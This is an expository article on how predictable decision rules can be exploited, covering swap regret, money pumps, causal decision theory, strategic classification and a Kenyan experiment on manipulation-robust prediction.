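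Poker and Go are constant-sum games, so in principle a program that learned with low regret while it played would be safe in the long run. But the usual guarantees take effect only after a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of available strategies. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a complete strategy specifies a move for each, so a learner choosing among all such strategies would have no useful guarantee until it had played more than about 10¹⁷² games.

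The game with Left, Mid and Right is not constant-sum. When the optimiser plays Bottom, a learner who moves from Left to Right gains 1 and the optimiser gains 2. This makes it possible for the optimiser to gain without pushing the learner below its floor.

A learner can still hold the optimiser to the Stackelberg value in such games if it meets a stricter standard called swap regret. External regret compares the learner's results with one action played throughout. Swap regret allows a different substitute for each action. If *iₜ* is the action the learner plays in round *t*, and *r(i, t)* is what action *i* would have earned in that round, then

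swap regret = max over *π* of Σ [*r(π(iₜ), t)* − *r(iₜ, t)*],

where *π* is any rule that assigns a substitute to each action, such as "play Mid wherever you played Right".

In the 1,000-round example, the learner earned 5 points in the first half, lost 5 just after the switch and earned nothing afterwards, for a total of 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, so the learner's external regret is 0. But Mid would have earned 1 point in each of the 495 rounds in which the learner played Right, so its swap regret is 495, or about half a point per round.

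A learner with low swap regret can't make this mistake. In any long game, the rounds can be grouped by the learner's action, and the frequencies of the optimiser's actions within each group form a mixed strategy. If the learner has low swap regret, its action in each sizeable group must be close to a best response to that mixed strategy, because otherwise it would have gained a lot by substituting another action throughout the group. The Stackelberg value is the most the optimiser can get from any mixed strategy when the learner gives a best response. The optimiser therefore averages at most about that value in each sizeable group, and so at most about that value overall.

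With only two actions, low external regret guarantees low swap regret. The only substitutions are to replace the first action with the second, the second with the first, or both. External regret limits the gain from each of the first two, and therefore from making both, so the example needs three actions. Deng and colleagues note that Blum and Mansour showed in 2005 how to convert any no-regret rule into one with low swap regret.

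### Whether the learner loses

The optimiser's extra gain in the example did not come from the learner. The learner ended with 0, the same as if the optimiser had committed to the Stackelberg strategy. The learner's swap regret of 495 is what it would have gained by playing Mid in the later rounds if the optimiser had carried on as before. But an optimiser who expected the learner to switch to Mid would not have kept playing Bottom. Against a learner with low swap regret, the optimiser could get at most about 0 per round in the long run, which it could achieve by playing close to the Stackelberg strategy. The learner would again end up with about 0.

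Durmann and Kleber make a similar argument in *Mean-Based Algorithms* (2026). They calculate that a mean-based learner's external regret in this game grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and conclude that such learners are predictable but not necessarily exploitable. They argue that following a known rule is a kind of commitment, and that committing first isn't always a disadvantage. They cite other work on repeated games and price competition in which both the learner and the optimiser gain.

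They also show that a mean-based rule doesn't guarantee low regret. For example, one action might pay ½, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while another pays 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. A learner who always picks the action with the highest total so far chooses the first action in round 2, the second in round 3, and so on, and each pays nothing when chosen. The learner earns almost nothing, while playing either action throughout would earn about ½ per round. This is the diagonal argument again, and a learner can avoid the problem by randomising when the totals are close. Durmann and Kleber prove that a suitably adjusted version of Exp3, a standard randomised rule, is both mean-based and no-regret, even if the learner sees only the payoffs of the actions it takes.

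A learner with no external regret can still earn far less than it would against an opponent who didn't exploit its rule. For example, Braverman and co-authors, who introduced mean-based learning in 2018, studied auctions in which a seller repeatedly offers an item to a mean-based buyer. As Durmann and Kleber describe the strategy, the seller starts with low prices, which encourages the buyer to bid high, and then raises them. The buyer keeps bidding high even after this becomes unprofitable, because high bids did so well at first.

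A simple version uses posted prices instead of bids. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer in half the rounds and 18 in the other half, and the seller can't tell which. If the seller must keep to one price, the best choice is 10. The buyer then buys every time, so the seller earns 10 per round and the buyer gains 4 on average. A price of 18 would earn the seller an average of only 9, because the buyer would buy only half the time.

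Now suppose the buyer keeps a separate running total for each value and buys as long as that total is positive. The seller gives the item away for 1,000 rounds and then charges 30 for the next 1,500:

- When the item is worth 10, the buyer gains 5,000 from 500 free items. It then loses 20 on each purchase and stops after 250.
- When the item is worth 18, the buyer gains 9,000 from 500 free items. It then loses 12 on each purchase and goes on for 750, until the last round.

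The seller makes 1,000 sales at 30 over 2,500 rounds, for a total of 30,000, or 12 per round instead of 10. The buyer ends up with nothing, whereas it would have kept 10,000 at a fixed price of 10. Yet it has no external regret, because no fixed policy would have done better against the same prices. Always buying items worth 18 and never buying those worth 10, for example, would also have left it with nothing.

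Braverman and co-authors proved that, with a more elaborate auction, the seller can collect almost everything the items are worth to the buyer, which would be nearly 14 per round here. They also found a learning rule that protects the buyer, which Deng and colleagues describe as a no-regret rule that limits the seller to the revenue of the best one-round auction. Low swap regret as defined above isn't enough to protect the buyer here, because the seller profits from not having to treat the two kinds of buyer separately. In the example, the buyer has no swap regret within either value, since it chooses between only two actions and its total for buying never falls below zero. But it would have gained 6,000 if it had stopped buying the items worth 18 when it stopped buying those worth 10.

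## Money pumps and other selected sequences of offers

The seller who gave items away before charging 30 for them made money by choosing the order of the offers. A trader can also make money this way from people who aren't learning anything, if their way of comparing options leads them to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### A shortcut with circular preferences

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) imagined an employer who cares much more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score. Otherwise, the employer picks the more experienced one.

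Suppose Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years' experience, Bob has 123 and four years, and Carol has 126 and two years. The employer prefers Ann to Bob and Bob to Carol, because a gap of 3 points doesn't count. But Ann and Carol are 6 points apart, so the employer prefers Carol to Ann. Such preferences are intransitive. (With transitive preferences, anyone who prefers Ann to Bob and Bob to Carol also prefers Ann to Carol.)

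If the employer compares two applicants and then compares the winner with the third, the third always gets the job. The person who arranges the comparisons can therefore choose who gets the job.

Tversky looked for this pattern in choices between gambles. Gamble *a* gave a 7/24 chance of $5.00, *c* a 9/24 chance of $4.50, and *e* an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with *b* and *d* in between. He wrote the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. From 18 Harvard students he picked eight whose first choices suggested the pattern, and had each choose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight had intransitive preferences, all in the predicted direction. One student chose *a* over *c* 70% of the time, *c* over *e* 60% of the time, and *e* over *a* 85% of the time.

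These results don't show how common such preferences are, because Tversky selected both the students and the gambles. In another group of 36 students, 13 met his screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the gaps between the chances. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsidered his data and more than 20 other studies, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was lacking. Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices between gambles fit any rule of this type.

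### One turn of the pump

Suppose someone choosing between two gambles picks the one with the larger prize if the chances of winning differ by 2/24 or less, and the one with the better chance if they differ by more. They own gamble *e*, and a trader who knows their rule offers them three swaps, each for a fee.

| Swap | Why the owner accepts | Fee | Expected value of the new gamble | Expected value minus all fees so far |
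|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Start with *e*) | | | $1.83 | $1.83 |
| *e* for *c* | Similar chance, prize 50 cents higher | 10 cents | $1.69 | $1.59 |
| *c* for *a* | Similar chance, prize 50 cents higher | 10 cents | $1.46 | $1.26 |
| *a* for *e* | Much better chance | 30 cents | $1.83 | $1.33 |

The owner has *e* again and is 50 cents poorer. The trader can repeat this sequence of offers, which is called a money pump, and four rounds would bring in $2.00, more than *e* is worth.

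The swap with the highest fee is a good deal for the owner, since the expected value of *e* is 37.5 cents higher than that of *a*. The owner loses on the two cheaper swaps, which together cost 20 cents in fees and 37.5 cents in expected value. The trader must also make the offers in the right order. If the trader first offered *a* in exchange for *e*, the owner would refuse, because a gap of 4/24 is too large to ignore.

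Tversky described a milder version with a car buyer who plans to get the simplest model for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, then a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64. Each addition seems negligible next to the price of the car. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car and then realises that the extras together aren't worth $504. He would have refused them if the salesman had offered them as a single package.

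Bettors with inconsistent probabilities are open to a similar trick called a Dutch book. This is a set of bets that each look fair to the bettor but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells them both collects $1.20 and pays out $1, without knowing anything about the weather. If both probabilities were 40%, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from them for a total of 80 cents and collect $1.

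### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Inconsistent probabilities are plainly a mistake, but a seller can also take money from people who follow a respected theory of rational choice. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make this argument about causal decision theory, which they call probably the most popular version of expected utility theory.

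The theory is best known for its answer to Newcomb's problem. A very accurate predictor has put $1,000 in a transparent box. It put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice can't affect what is already inside and taking both always yields $1,000 more. Evidential decision theorists take only the opaque box, because choosing it is strong evidence that it contains the million.

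In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. The buyer and seller both know that her predictions are right 75% of the time.

Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money unless the seller predicted box 1, so it contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂. Box 2 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of containing money. Its expected contents are at least $1.50, so causal decision theory recommends buying a box, for an expected profit of at least 50 cents.

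But whichever box the buyer takes, the seller had a 75% chance of predicting that choice, so the box contains $3 only a quarter of the time. It contains 75 cents on average, so the buyer loses an average of 25 cents per purchase.

In *How does this allow extracting money from CDTheorists?*, a forum discussion of the example, a commenter objected that a buyer who knows all this expects to lose and should decline. The reply was that 75 cents is the expected content of a box given that the buyer takes it. Causal decision theory doesn't use that figure, because taking a box doesn't change what is in it. Once the buyer has paid, however, they agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

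The seller can also make the loss certain. Suppose she makes her prediction and then, on Monday, offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. On Monday, the buyer knows that they will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents on it. So they pay the 20 cents, although they could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

### Replies for causal decision theory

Even if a careful buyer is hard to predict, the seller needs only a slight advantage over chance. If she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the box she predicts the buyer won't take, the buyer still values at least one of the boxes at $1.05 or more. The box they buy for $1 contains 94.5 cents on average, so they lose an average of 5.5 cents. People are often that predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.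 If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller with a copy of its code could predict it perfectly.

If the seller couldn't predict a fair coin toss, a buyer who used one to choose the box would gain 50 cents on average instead of losing money. But under causal decision theory, tossing the coin is never better than buying the more promising box, and it is just as good only when the two boxes look equally promising. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so the causal buyer chooses a box without it and is predictable again.

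Some causal theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best to someone who knows they are going to make it. In this example, no option is ratifiable. A buyer who knows they will take box 1 would rather have box 2, and vice versa. A buyer who knows they will decline concludes that both boxes probably contain $3, so they would rather buy one.

Causal theorists could also accept the loss. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer, and *On Functional Decision Theory* gives the causal theorists' usual reply, which is that the predictor rewards an irrational choice. That reply is harder to make about the box sale. At least one box always contains $3, so buying the right box would always have made a profit. But the buyer usually picks the wrong one, and they could have declined to buy at no cost.

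The buyer can avoid the loss by using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one and judging each option by its worst expected result, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's standard. Suppose the set includes one distribution in which box 1 has only a 25% chance of containing money and another in which box 2 does. Buying either box then has a worst expected result of −25 cents, so the buyer declines. The buyer still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that yields $1,000 more under every distribution. But this standard can make the buyer too cautious. If the seller filled one box at random, without predicting anything, a buyer who kept the same set would turn down an average profit of 50 cents.

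Evidential decision theory declines the boxes, but it has a similar weakness. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a program that invests in shares and assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty, who can read the program's code, finds out whether there is a scandal. He then demands, say, $100 million, and explains that he makes this demand only if there is no scandal and he predicts that the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. An evidential decision theorist treats paying as good evidence that there is no scandal, so it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million.

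The payment doesn't prevent any scandals, and the researcher profits by choosing when to demand it. A program that would pay receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and its expected loss is about $100.2 million. A program that would refuse receives the demand only when there is a scandal, and its expected loss is $0.6 million.

### What a possible loss proves

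*Money-Pump Arguments* sets out the view that exploitable preferences are irrational. A money-pump argument for a requirement of rationality is meant to show that anyone who violates the requirement, but is otherwise rational, would in some possible situation pay for something they could have kept for free. This possible loss is evidence of a fault in the person's preferences, even if they never meet a trader who would exploit them.

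The money-pump argument requires a victim who knows the whole decision problem in advance. Someone who sees that three swaps will bring them back to *e* can refuse before the last one, but a trader can also use that foresight against them.

Suppose the person with the circular preferences starts with *a*. The trader says, "Pay me 5 cents and I'll leave. Otherwise I'll offer you *c* for *a*, and if you refuse that, I'll offer you *e* for *a*." The person reasons backwards:

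- If offered *e*, they would take it, because they prefer *e* to *a*.
- So refusing *c* would leave them with *e*. They prefer *c* to *e*, so they would take *c*.
- So refusing to pay would leave them with *c*. They prefer *a*, even after paying 5 cents, so they pay.

They could have kept *a* without paying by refusing every offer. The causal buyer who pays 20 cents on Monday has the same problem, because both people pay to avoid what they expect themselves to do later.

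The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a solution called resolute choice, in which people adopt a plan and carry it out even if they would otherwise choose differently when the time comes. A resolute person in this example plans to refuse everything and keeps *a*. If the trader does offer *e*, they have to turn it down even though they prefer it. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that people can bind themselves to arbitrary plans. They also point out that a causal decision theorist who followed the best plan would decline to pay on Monday but would still buy a box in the one-day version, because there is no earlier time to plan.

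Another difficulty is that a plan can make a choice depend on irrelevant earlier events. A causal decision theorist who could make a plan before the predictor studied them would plan to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but would take both without that opportunity. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the opportunity is an earlier decision about whether to eat a peppermint.

Even people who construct these arguments disagree about their force. In a forum post presenting a different Dutch book against causal decision theory, Abram wondered how special a status such arguments should have. Oesterheld and Conitzer are more confident, calling their own example devastating for the standard version of the theory. They note that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, so it would be odd for supporters of that principle to dismiss this one.

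### How often people lose money this way

A person can also stop trading once they notice that they are going in circles. Documented human money pumps are hard to find, though this may not be the reason. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched 107 articles for anyone who had been continually exploited because of intransitive choices, and found no one.

In a preference reversal, a person chooses one lottery over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Suppose someone prefers lottery A, which has a good chance of a small prize, to lottery B, which has a smaller chance of a large one, yet values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell them B for $5, give them A in exchange for B, and then buy A back for $3, which leaves them with neither lottery and $2 less than they started with.

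Of 1,036 articles on the subject, only four had tested whether preference reversals cost people money. People mostly learned quickly in these experiments. In one, the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of trading, and was below 5% after the ninth. In another, with no limit on the number of trades, reversals dropped from 55 to one after three. In a third, people reversed their preferences as often as before, but the average loss from each reversal fell by 39%.

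Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for losses is not evidence that there are none. Their standard of continual exploitation also excludes the car buyer, who pays for the extras only once. The people in these experiments could learn because they faced the same trick repeatedly and saw the result each time. A trader who finds new customers, or changes the offers as spammers change their messages, doesn't need to use the same trick on the same person twice.

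### Judging a rule by its environment

Arkes and colleagues also object to consistency as a test of good decisions. Someone who is 99% confident that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% confident that it does, is perfectly consistent. They cite an estimate that about 330,000 people died because the South African government held a similar belief and delayed treatment. Someone who gave 99.9% to HIV causing AIDS and 1% to the opposite would be inconsistent, but a bookmaker could make less than a cent from them on a $1 bet. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) measured beliefs about a screening test for prostate cancer among 125 academics, mostly economists. The consistency of these beliefs did not correlate with their accuracy.

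The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others propose an alternative, ecological rationality, which judges a heuristic by how well it achieves its user's goals in the environment where they use it. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues write in *Studies in Ecological Rationality* that simple heuristics "are not per se rational or irrational". To evaluate one, researchers identify the goal, the available rules and the structure of the environment, then work out where each rule outperforms the others.

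For example, a shop owner might compare two sites by giving 4 points for a busy street, 2 for parking and 1 for low rent. If only one site is on a busy street, it scores at least 4 and the other at most 3, so the owner can choose it without checking parking or rent. Rules that stop at the first important difference are called lexicographic, and Tversky's employer uses one that ignores small differences.

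Arkes and colleagues report a study of 51 environments. In 90% to 97% of comparisons, at least one of three conditions was met, and under any of them the simple rule gives the same answer as a weighted sum. If people have to estimate the weights from a small sample, the simple rule is likely to predict new cases better, because the weighted sum also fits chance patterns in the sample.

Tversky doubted that his students' choices were necessarily irrational. He thought that shortcuts like theirs could approximate people's true preferences very well, but that people who use them assume the world has not been set up to exploit these shortcuts. He added that he had designed his experiments to exploit them.

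### Simple rules against strategic opponents

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued that simple rules fail against intelligent competitors: "Catching a ball is one problem; catching a liar is another." Spiliopoulos and Hertwig (2020) tested this claim in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, using computer simulations of two-player games played only once, with both players choosing their actions at the same time.

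The comparison covered ten rules, each playing against all ten, including itself. The payoffs were random, with an average of zero. Each player had between two and 20 actions, and up to 80% of the payoffs were missing, so the players had to estimate them. The simplest successful rule, Level-1, ignores the opponent's payoffs and picks the action with the highest average payoff, as if the opponent moved at random. Level-2 picks the best reply to Level-1, and Level-3 picks the best reply to Level-2. The Nash rule picks an action from a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions where neither player can gain by changing only their own action.

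The table shows average payoffs. The last column shows how each rule did against whichever of the ten was worst for it, in games where the players' interests tended to conflict.

| Rule | Neutral games, all opponents | Conflicting interests, all opponents | Conflicting interests, worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 | 25.7 | 16.0 | −23.5 |
| Level-2 | 23.3 | 12.4 | −39.1 |
| Level-3 | 21.6 | 12.1 | −2.1 |
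| Maximin (highest minimum payoff) | 16.5 | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Nash | 18.7 | 1.9 | −8.7 |
| Random choice | 0.9 | −4.3 | −15.3 |

Level-1 beat the much more complex Nash rule on average in both kinds of game, so Sterelny's objection is too sweeping. But when one player's gain tended to be the other's loss, Level-1 did worse against its worst opponent than random choice did. Level-1 is easy to predict, and in these games a Level-2 player who works out its move and picks the best reply usually lowers Level-1's score. Maximin gave up 3.5 points on average and was the only rule in the table with a positive result against its worst opponent.

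Whether Level-1 or maximin does better depends on the share *s* of opponents who always use the rule that is worst for Level-1. If the rest are the ordinary mixture, Level-1 averages 16.0 − 39.5*s* and maximin averages at least 12.5 − 8.7*s*. Maximin is ahead when *s* is above about 11%, and possibly at lower values.

The Nash rule's poor results partly reflect how Spiliopoulos and Hertwig defined it. They considered only equilibria in which no player randomises, and had the rule pick an action at random if a game had none. When players' interests conflicted and no payoffs were missing, 21% of games with two actions per player had no such equilibrium, as did 93% of games with 20. In games that did have one, the Nash rule was among the best on average. The simulations therefore don't show how simple rules compare with the randomised strategies that protect players in poker or rock-paper-scissors.

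Level-1 was the most common rule among players, or tied for most common, in six of the 11 analyses of laboratory experiments that Spiliopoulos and Hertwig reviewed. But in games that reward outguessing the other player, its popularity gives opponents a reason to use Level-2, and if enough of them do, Level-3 becomes worthwhile. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig expect Level-1 to remain important in many environments even when players adapt, although they did not simulate this.

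## People who adapt to a decision rule

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books at home to help choose its pupils. Parents who knew this could buy books and leave them unread in the attic. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce the problem of classifying people who respond to the classifier. The parents don't gain from the school's mistakes as such, and both the school and the parents gain when a good student is admitted, so the paper doesn't treat the problem as a zero-sum game.

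### Publishing the rule first

Their model is a game with three steps:

1. The institution publishes a rule *f*, which gives each set of features +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. Each person, whose real features are *x*, chooses to show the features *y* that maximise *f(y)* − *c(x, y)*, where *c(x, y)* is what it costs to appear as *y*.
3. The institution succeeds with that person if *f(y)* is the right decision for someone whose real features are *x*.

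Acceptance is worth 2 units more than rejection, so a person who would be rejected changes their features if they can get accepted for less than 2 units. The institution wants the rule that is right most often after these changes. It commits to a rule first and the applicants respond, so its best possible accuracy is a Stackelberg value.

Hardt and colleagues found a fast way to get close to this value when costs are separable, which means that

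*c(x, y)* = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

In the school example, *c*₁ and *c*₂ could both be the price of a family's books. A family with 50 books pays for 50 more to look like a family with 100, and pays nothing to look like a family with 20. Let *m* be the lowest *c*₂ among the features that the rule accepts. A person can get accepted for less than 2 exactly when *c*₁(*x*) is above *m* − 2. However complicated the published rule is, it ends up accepting everyone whose *c*₁ is above some threshold, so the institution only has to choose that threshold.

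When the cost of changing features can take any form, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls separable costs unrealistic, because they imply that changing between any two sets of features is free in at least one direction. A pianist and a violinist, for example, would each have to practise to pass for the other, so neither change is free.

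### Who pays for a higher threshold

Suppose applicants to a school have real scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with at least 60 are qualified. Applicants can fake a higher score, which doesn't make them any more qualified. Faking each point takes effort, and for every applicant, getting in is worth the effort of faking up to ten points. If the school sets the threshold at 60, everyone between 50 and 60 gets in by faking, and the school is wrong about 10% of applicants. If it anticipates this and sets the threshold at 70, it makes no mistakes.

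| Real score | Threshold of 60 | Threshold of 70 | Average loss to the applicant from the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | Rejected | Rejected | 0 |
| 50 to 60 | Accepted, after paying 5 on average | Rejected | 5 |
| 60 to 70 | Accepted at no cost | Accepted, after paying 5 on average | 5 |
| Above 70 | Accepted at no cost | Accepted at no cost | 0 |

The school gains and no applicant does. Qualified applicants who score between 60 and 70 now have to fake points to get a place they deserved anyway. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the cost to qualified people of getting accepted. It shows that, for a broad class of costs, the rule that is best for the institution places a higher burden on individuals than any other Nash equilibrium.

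The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose half the applicants are disadvantaged and pay 2 per point, so they will fake at most five points. A threshold of 70 now shuts out qualified disadvantaged applicants between 60 and 65. A threshold of 65 lets them in, but also admits unqualified advantaged applicants between 55 and 60. At either threshold, or any between them, the school is wrong about 2.5% of all applicants. A school that only counts its errors has no reason to prefer one of these thresholds to another, even though the choice greatly affects who suffers from the errors.

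### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past statistical relationships are a poor basis for forecasting the effects of a new policy, because people choose their behaviour with the policy in mind and will change it when the policy changes. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) describes Goodhart's observation about money as a precursor of it.

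The usual response is to estimate people's aims and constraints, which should change less than their behaviour does, and use them to work out how people would act under each policy. Economists call such models structural. In the school example, the relationship between the score an applicant shows and their real quality changes with the threshold, but the value of a place and how hard it is to gain a point stay the same. The school needs to know these two things to choose 70. Goodhart returned to the subject in a 2023 article with Christopher Hennessy, *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning: A Structural Perspective*.

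Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when the spammers adapted only a little and the assumed costs of adapting were partly wrong. However, the spammers' responses came from a model. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured the costs and responses of real people in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

### The Kenya experiment

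Many Kenyans borrow small sums through apps that set the loan amount based on how the applicant uses their phone. Björkegren and colleagues built a similar app that paid rewards instead of making loans, and 1,557 people in Nairobi installed it. It recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many calls they made and how often they charged the battery.

To measure the cost of manipulating each behaviour, the researchers recorded what people did in weeks without incentives. In other weeks they offered each person payments for a single behaviour, picked at random. One offer was 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. They assumed that changing a behaviour by *d* costs ½*cd*², so each further change is harder than the last. Under this assumption, someone who earns *β* per action adds *β*/*c* actions, so the researchers could estimate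 *c* from how much people changed their behaviour. The table shows what their estimates imply for a typical participant.

| Behaviour | Estimated *c* | Extra actions per week for 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |

People in the top tenth for gaming ability found manipulation at least twice as easy as those in the bottom tenth. Such differences do more harm than the average response to the rule. If a rule leads everybody to make 10 more calls, the institution can subtract 10 and lose no information, but if some people make 20 more and others none, the number of calls becomes a worse guide to what the institution wants to know.

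The researchers then trained two kinds of rule to predict characteristics such as income and intelligence. With a single behaviour *x* and a target *y*, a standard rule picks *α* and *β* to minimise the average of (*y* − *α* − *βx*)². The strategy-robust rule instead minimises the average of

(*y* − *α* − *β*(*x* + *β*/*c*))²,

which replaces the behaviour in the records with the behaviour that the rule itself would cause. For income, the standard rule rewarded calls and incoming texts and penalised outgoing texts. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls, cut the penalty for outgoing texts by almost three-quarters and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

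In the last stage, the researchers offered rewards for being classed as a particular type of person, such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app took the participant for someone with a high income. Some saw only the offer. Others also saw the formula, with a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The researchers compared each payment with what the person should have received given their actual characteristics. The typical errors across all the targets were:

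| | Formula secret | Formula published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rules | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rules raised their error by 23%, while publishing the robust rules raised theirs by 11%. An institution that switched from secret standard rules to published robust ones would see its error rise by only 9.3%. A 2020 draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, put this last increase at about 8%.

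The evidence that robust rules do better than standard ones when published is firmer than the evidence that publishing increases error. An online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) repeats the comparison using only people whom the researchers had never paid for any of the behaviours in the rule they faced. The published robust rules again had an error about 12% lower than the published standard ones. But publishing the standard rules no longer increased their error, which was $5.12 when they were secret and $4.68 when they were published. The $5.12 is imprecise, with a standard error of 45 cents, so this doesn't refute the 23% increase, but it suggests caution about the exact figure.

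The researchers also preferred targets for which the two kinds of rule differed, which they acknowledge tends to select cases sensitive to manipulation. For income alone, the difference when the rules were published was 19 cents and could easily have been due to chance. That is unsurprising, since the estimated costs imply that a typical participant could add only about five cents to their payment by gaming the standard income rule.

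Phone use was also a weak predictor of income and intelligence to begin with, explaining less than 3% of the variation in either. Using it reduces the typical error by only about 1.3% compared with paying everyone the same amount, so even mild manipulation could make the formula worse than having none.

The cost estimates were better at ranking rules than at predicting their errors. The model predicted an error of $7.78 for the published standard rules, far above the actual $4.64, but its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rules was close. According to the appendix, the method works by avoiding rules that are prone to manipulation, and rough cost estimates may be enough. In a separate survey, the researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Costs based on these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but in simulations, using them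 improved the income rule substantially and made the intelligence rule very slightly worse.

### Keeping the rule secret

Most institutions rely on secrecy instead, and in Kenya secrecy worked fairly well over one-week periods. Participants who knew only the target often guessed wrong about what the formula rewarded. Across all the secret rules, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that lowered the payment, compared with 26% when the formula was public.

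People have longer than a week to study a real lender. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent several months testing a lender's app with 30 SIM cards, worked out how it approved loans, took $30,000 in a single day and vanished. Hardt and colleagues note more generally that information leaks, outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions, and the law sometimes requires institutions to explain how they decide. A secret rule may therefore look accurate for years and then suddenly fail.

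In one variant Manheim discusses, an institution chooses its measure after people have acted. This lets it penalise gaming that it notices, but also lets officials favour whom they like. In the other, the institution announces the measures but randomises their weights, so effort spent on gaming any one of them may be wasted. He warns that secrecy in general weakens trust and makes it harder for people to learn what the institution wants from them. But besides preventing manipulation, secrecy has the advantage that people who know the goal but not the measure may simply pursue the goal.

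Institutions can also drop the features that are easiest to manipulate. *Strategic Feature Selection* notes that policymakers often do this, although researchers don't yet understand well when it improves predictions. In simulations based on the Kenyan estimates, dropping these features also removed useful information, and the robust rules did better.

### Retraining

An institution that keeps its rule secret usually also retrains it regularly on recent data. Suppose the school in the earlier example starts with a threshold of 60 and learns each year which pupils were qualified. In the version where everyone pays 1 per point, all the pupils who showed a score of exactly 60 are unqualified, so the school raises the threshold to 61. The next year, nine-tenths of those at the threshold are unqualified, and the school raises it to 62.

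This stops at 65. Half of the applicants who show a 65 are now qualified, with real scores between 60 and 65, and half are not, so according to the records, rejecting them all would turn away as many qualified pupils as unqualified ones. The school stays at 65 and keeps wrongly admitting 5% of all applicants. It doesn't see that as the threshold rose, the qualified half would fake a few more points to clear it, while more and more of the unqualified half would give up.

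If the school did set the threshold at 70, its records would not show that 70 was the right choice. Everyone with a real score between 60 and 70 would show a 70, so no recorded scores would fall between 60 and 70, and a threshold of 61 would fit the data equally well. An institution that has found the best rule therefore has to keep using it despite what its own data suggest, like the user in the earlier example whose records under rule B made rule A look better.

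Frankel and Kartik point out in *Improving Information* that some institutions, such as a search engine or a government, can commit to a flatter rule, which gives manipulable data less weight than the data seem to deserve. Lenders who compete using the same credit scores cannot, because the market settles on whatever rule is best given the scores that people already show.

Retraining can also keep switching between bad rules. In one simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, half the people found manipulation ten times as costly as the other half did, and the institution couldn't tell them apart. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining alternated between two rules, with errors of about 4,200 and 1,490, and was still doing so after a thousand rounds, although each new rule had looked accurate on the latest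 data. The robust rule's error was 6.9. The researchers chose the numbers to show a large effect, and retraining did much better with the costs they measured in Kenya. There, it came close to the robust rules after about four rounds but then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it ended up worse than no retraining.

The outcome can also depend on how quickly each side adapts relative to the other. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) describes a model in which people take time to adapt, and the institution can steer the game to one of two equilibria by acting either proactively or reactively.

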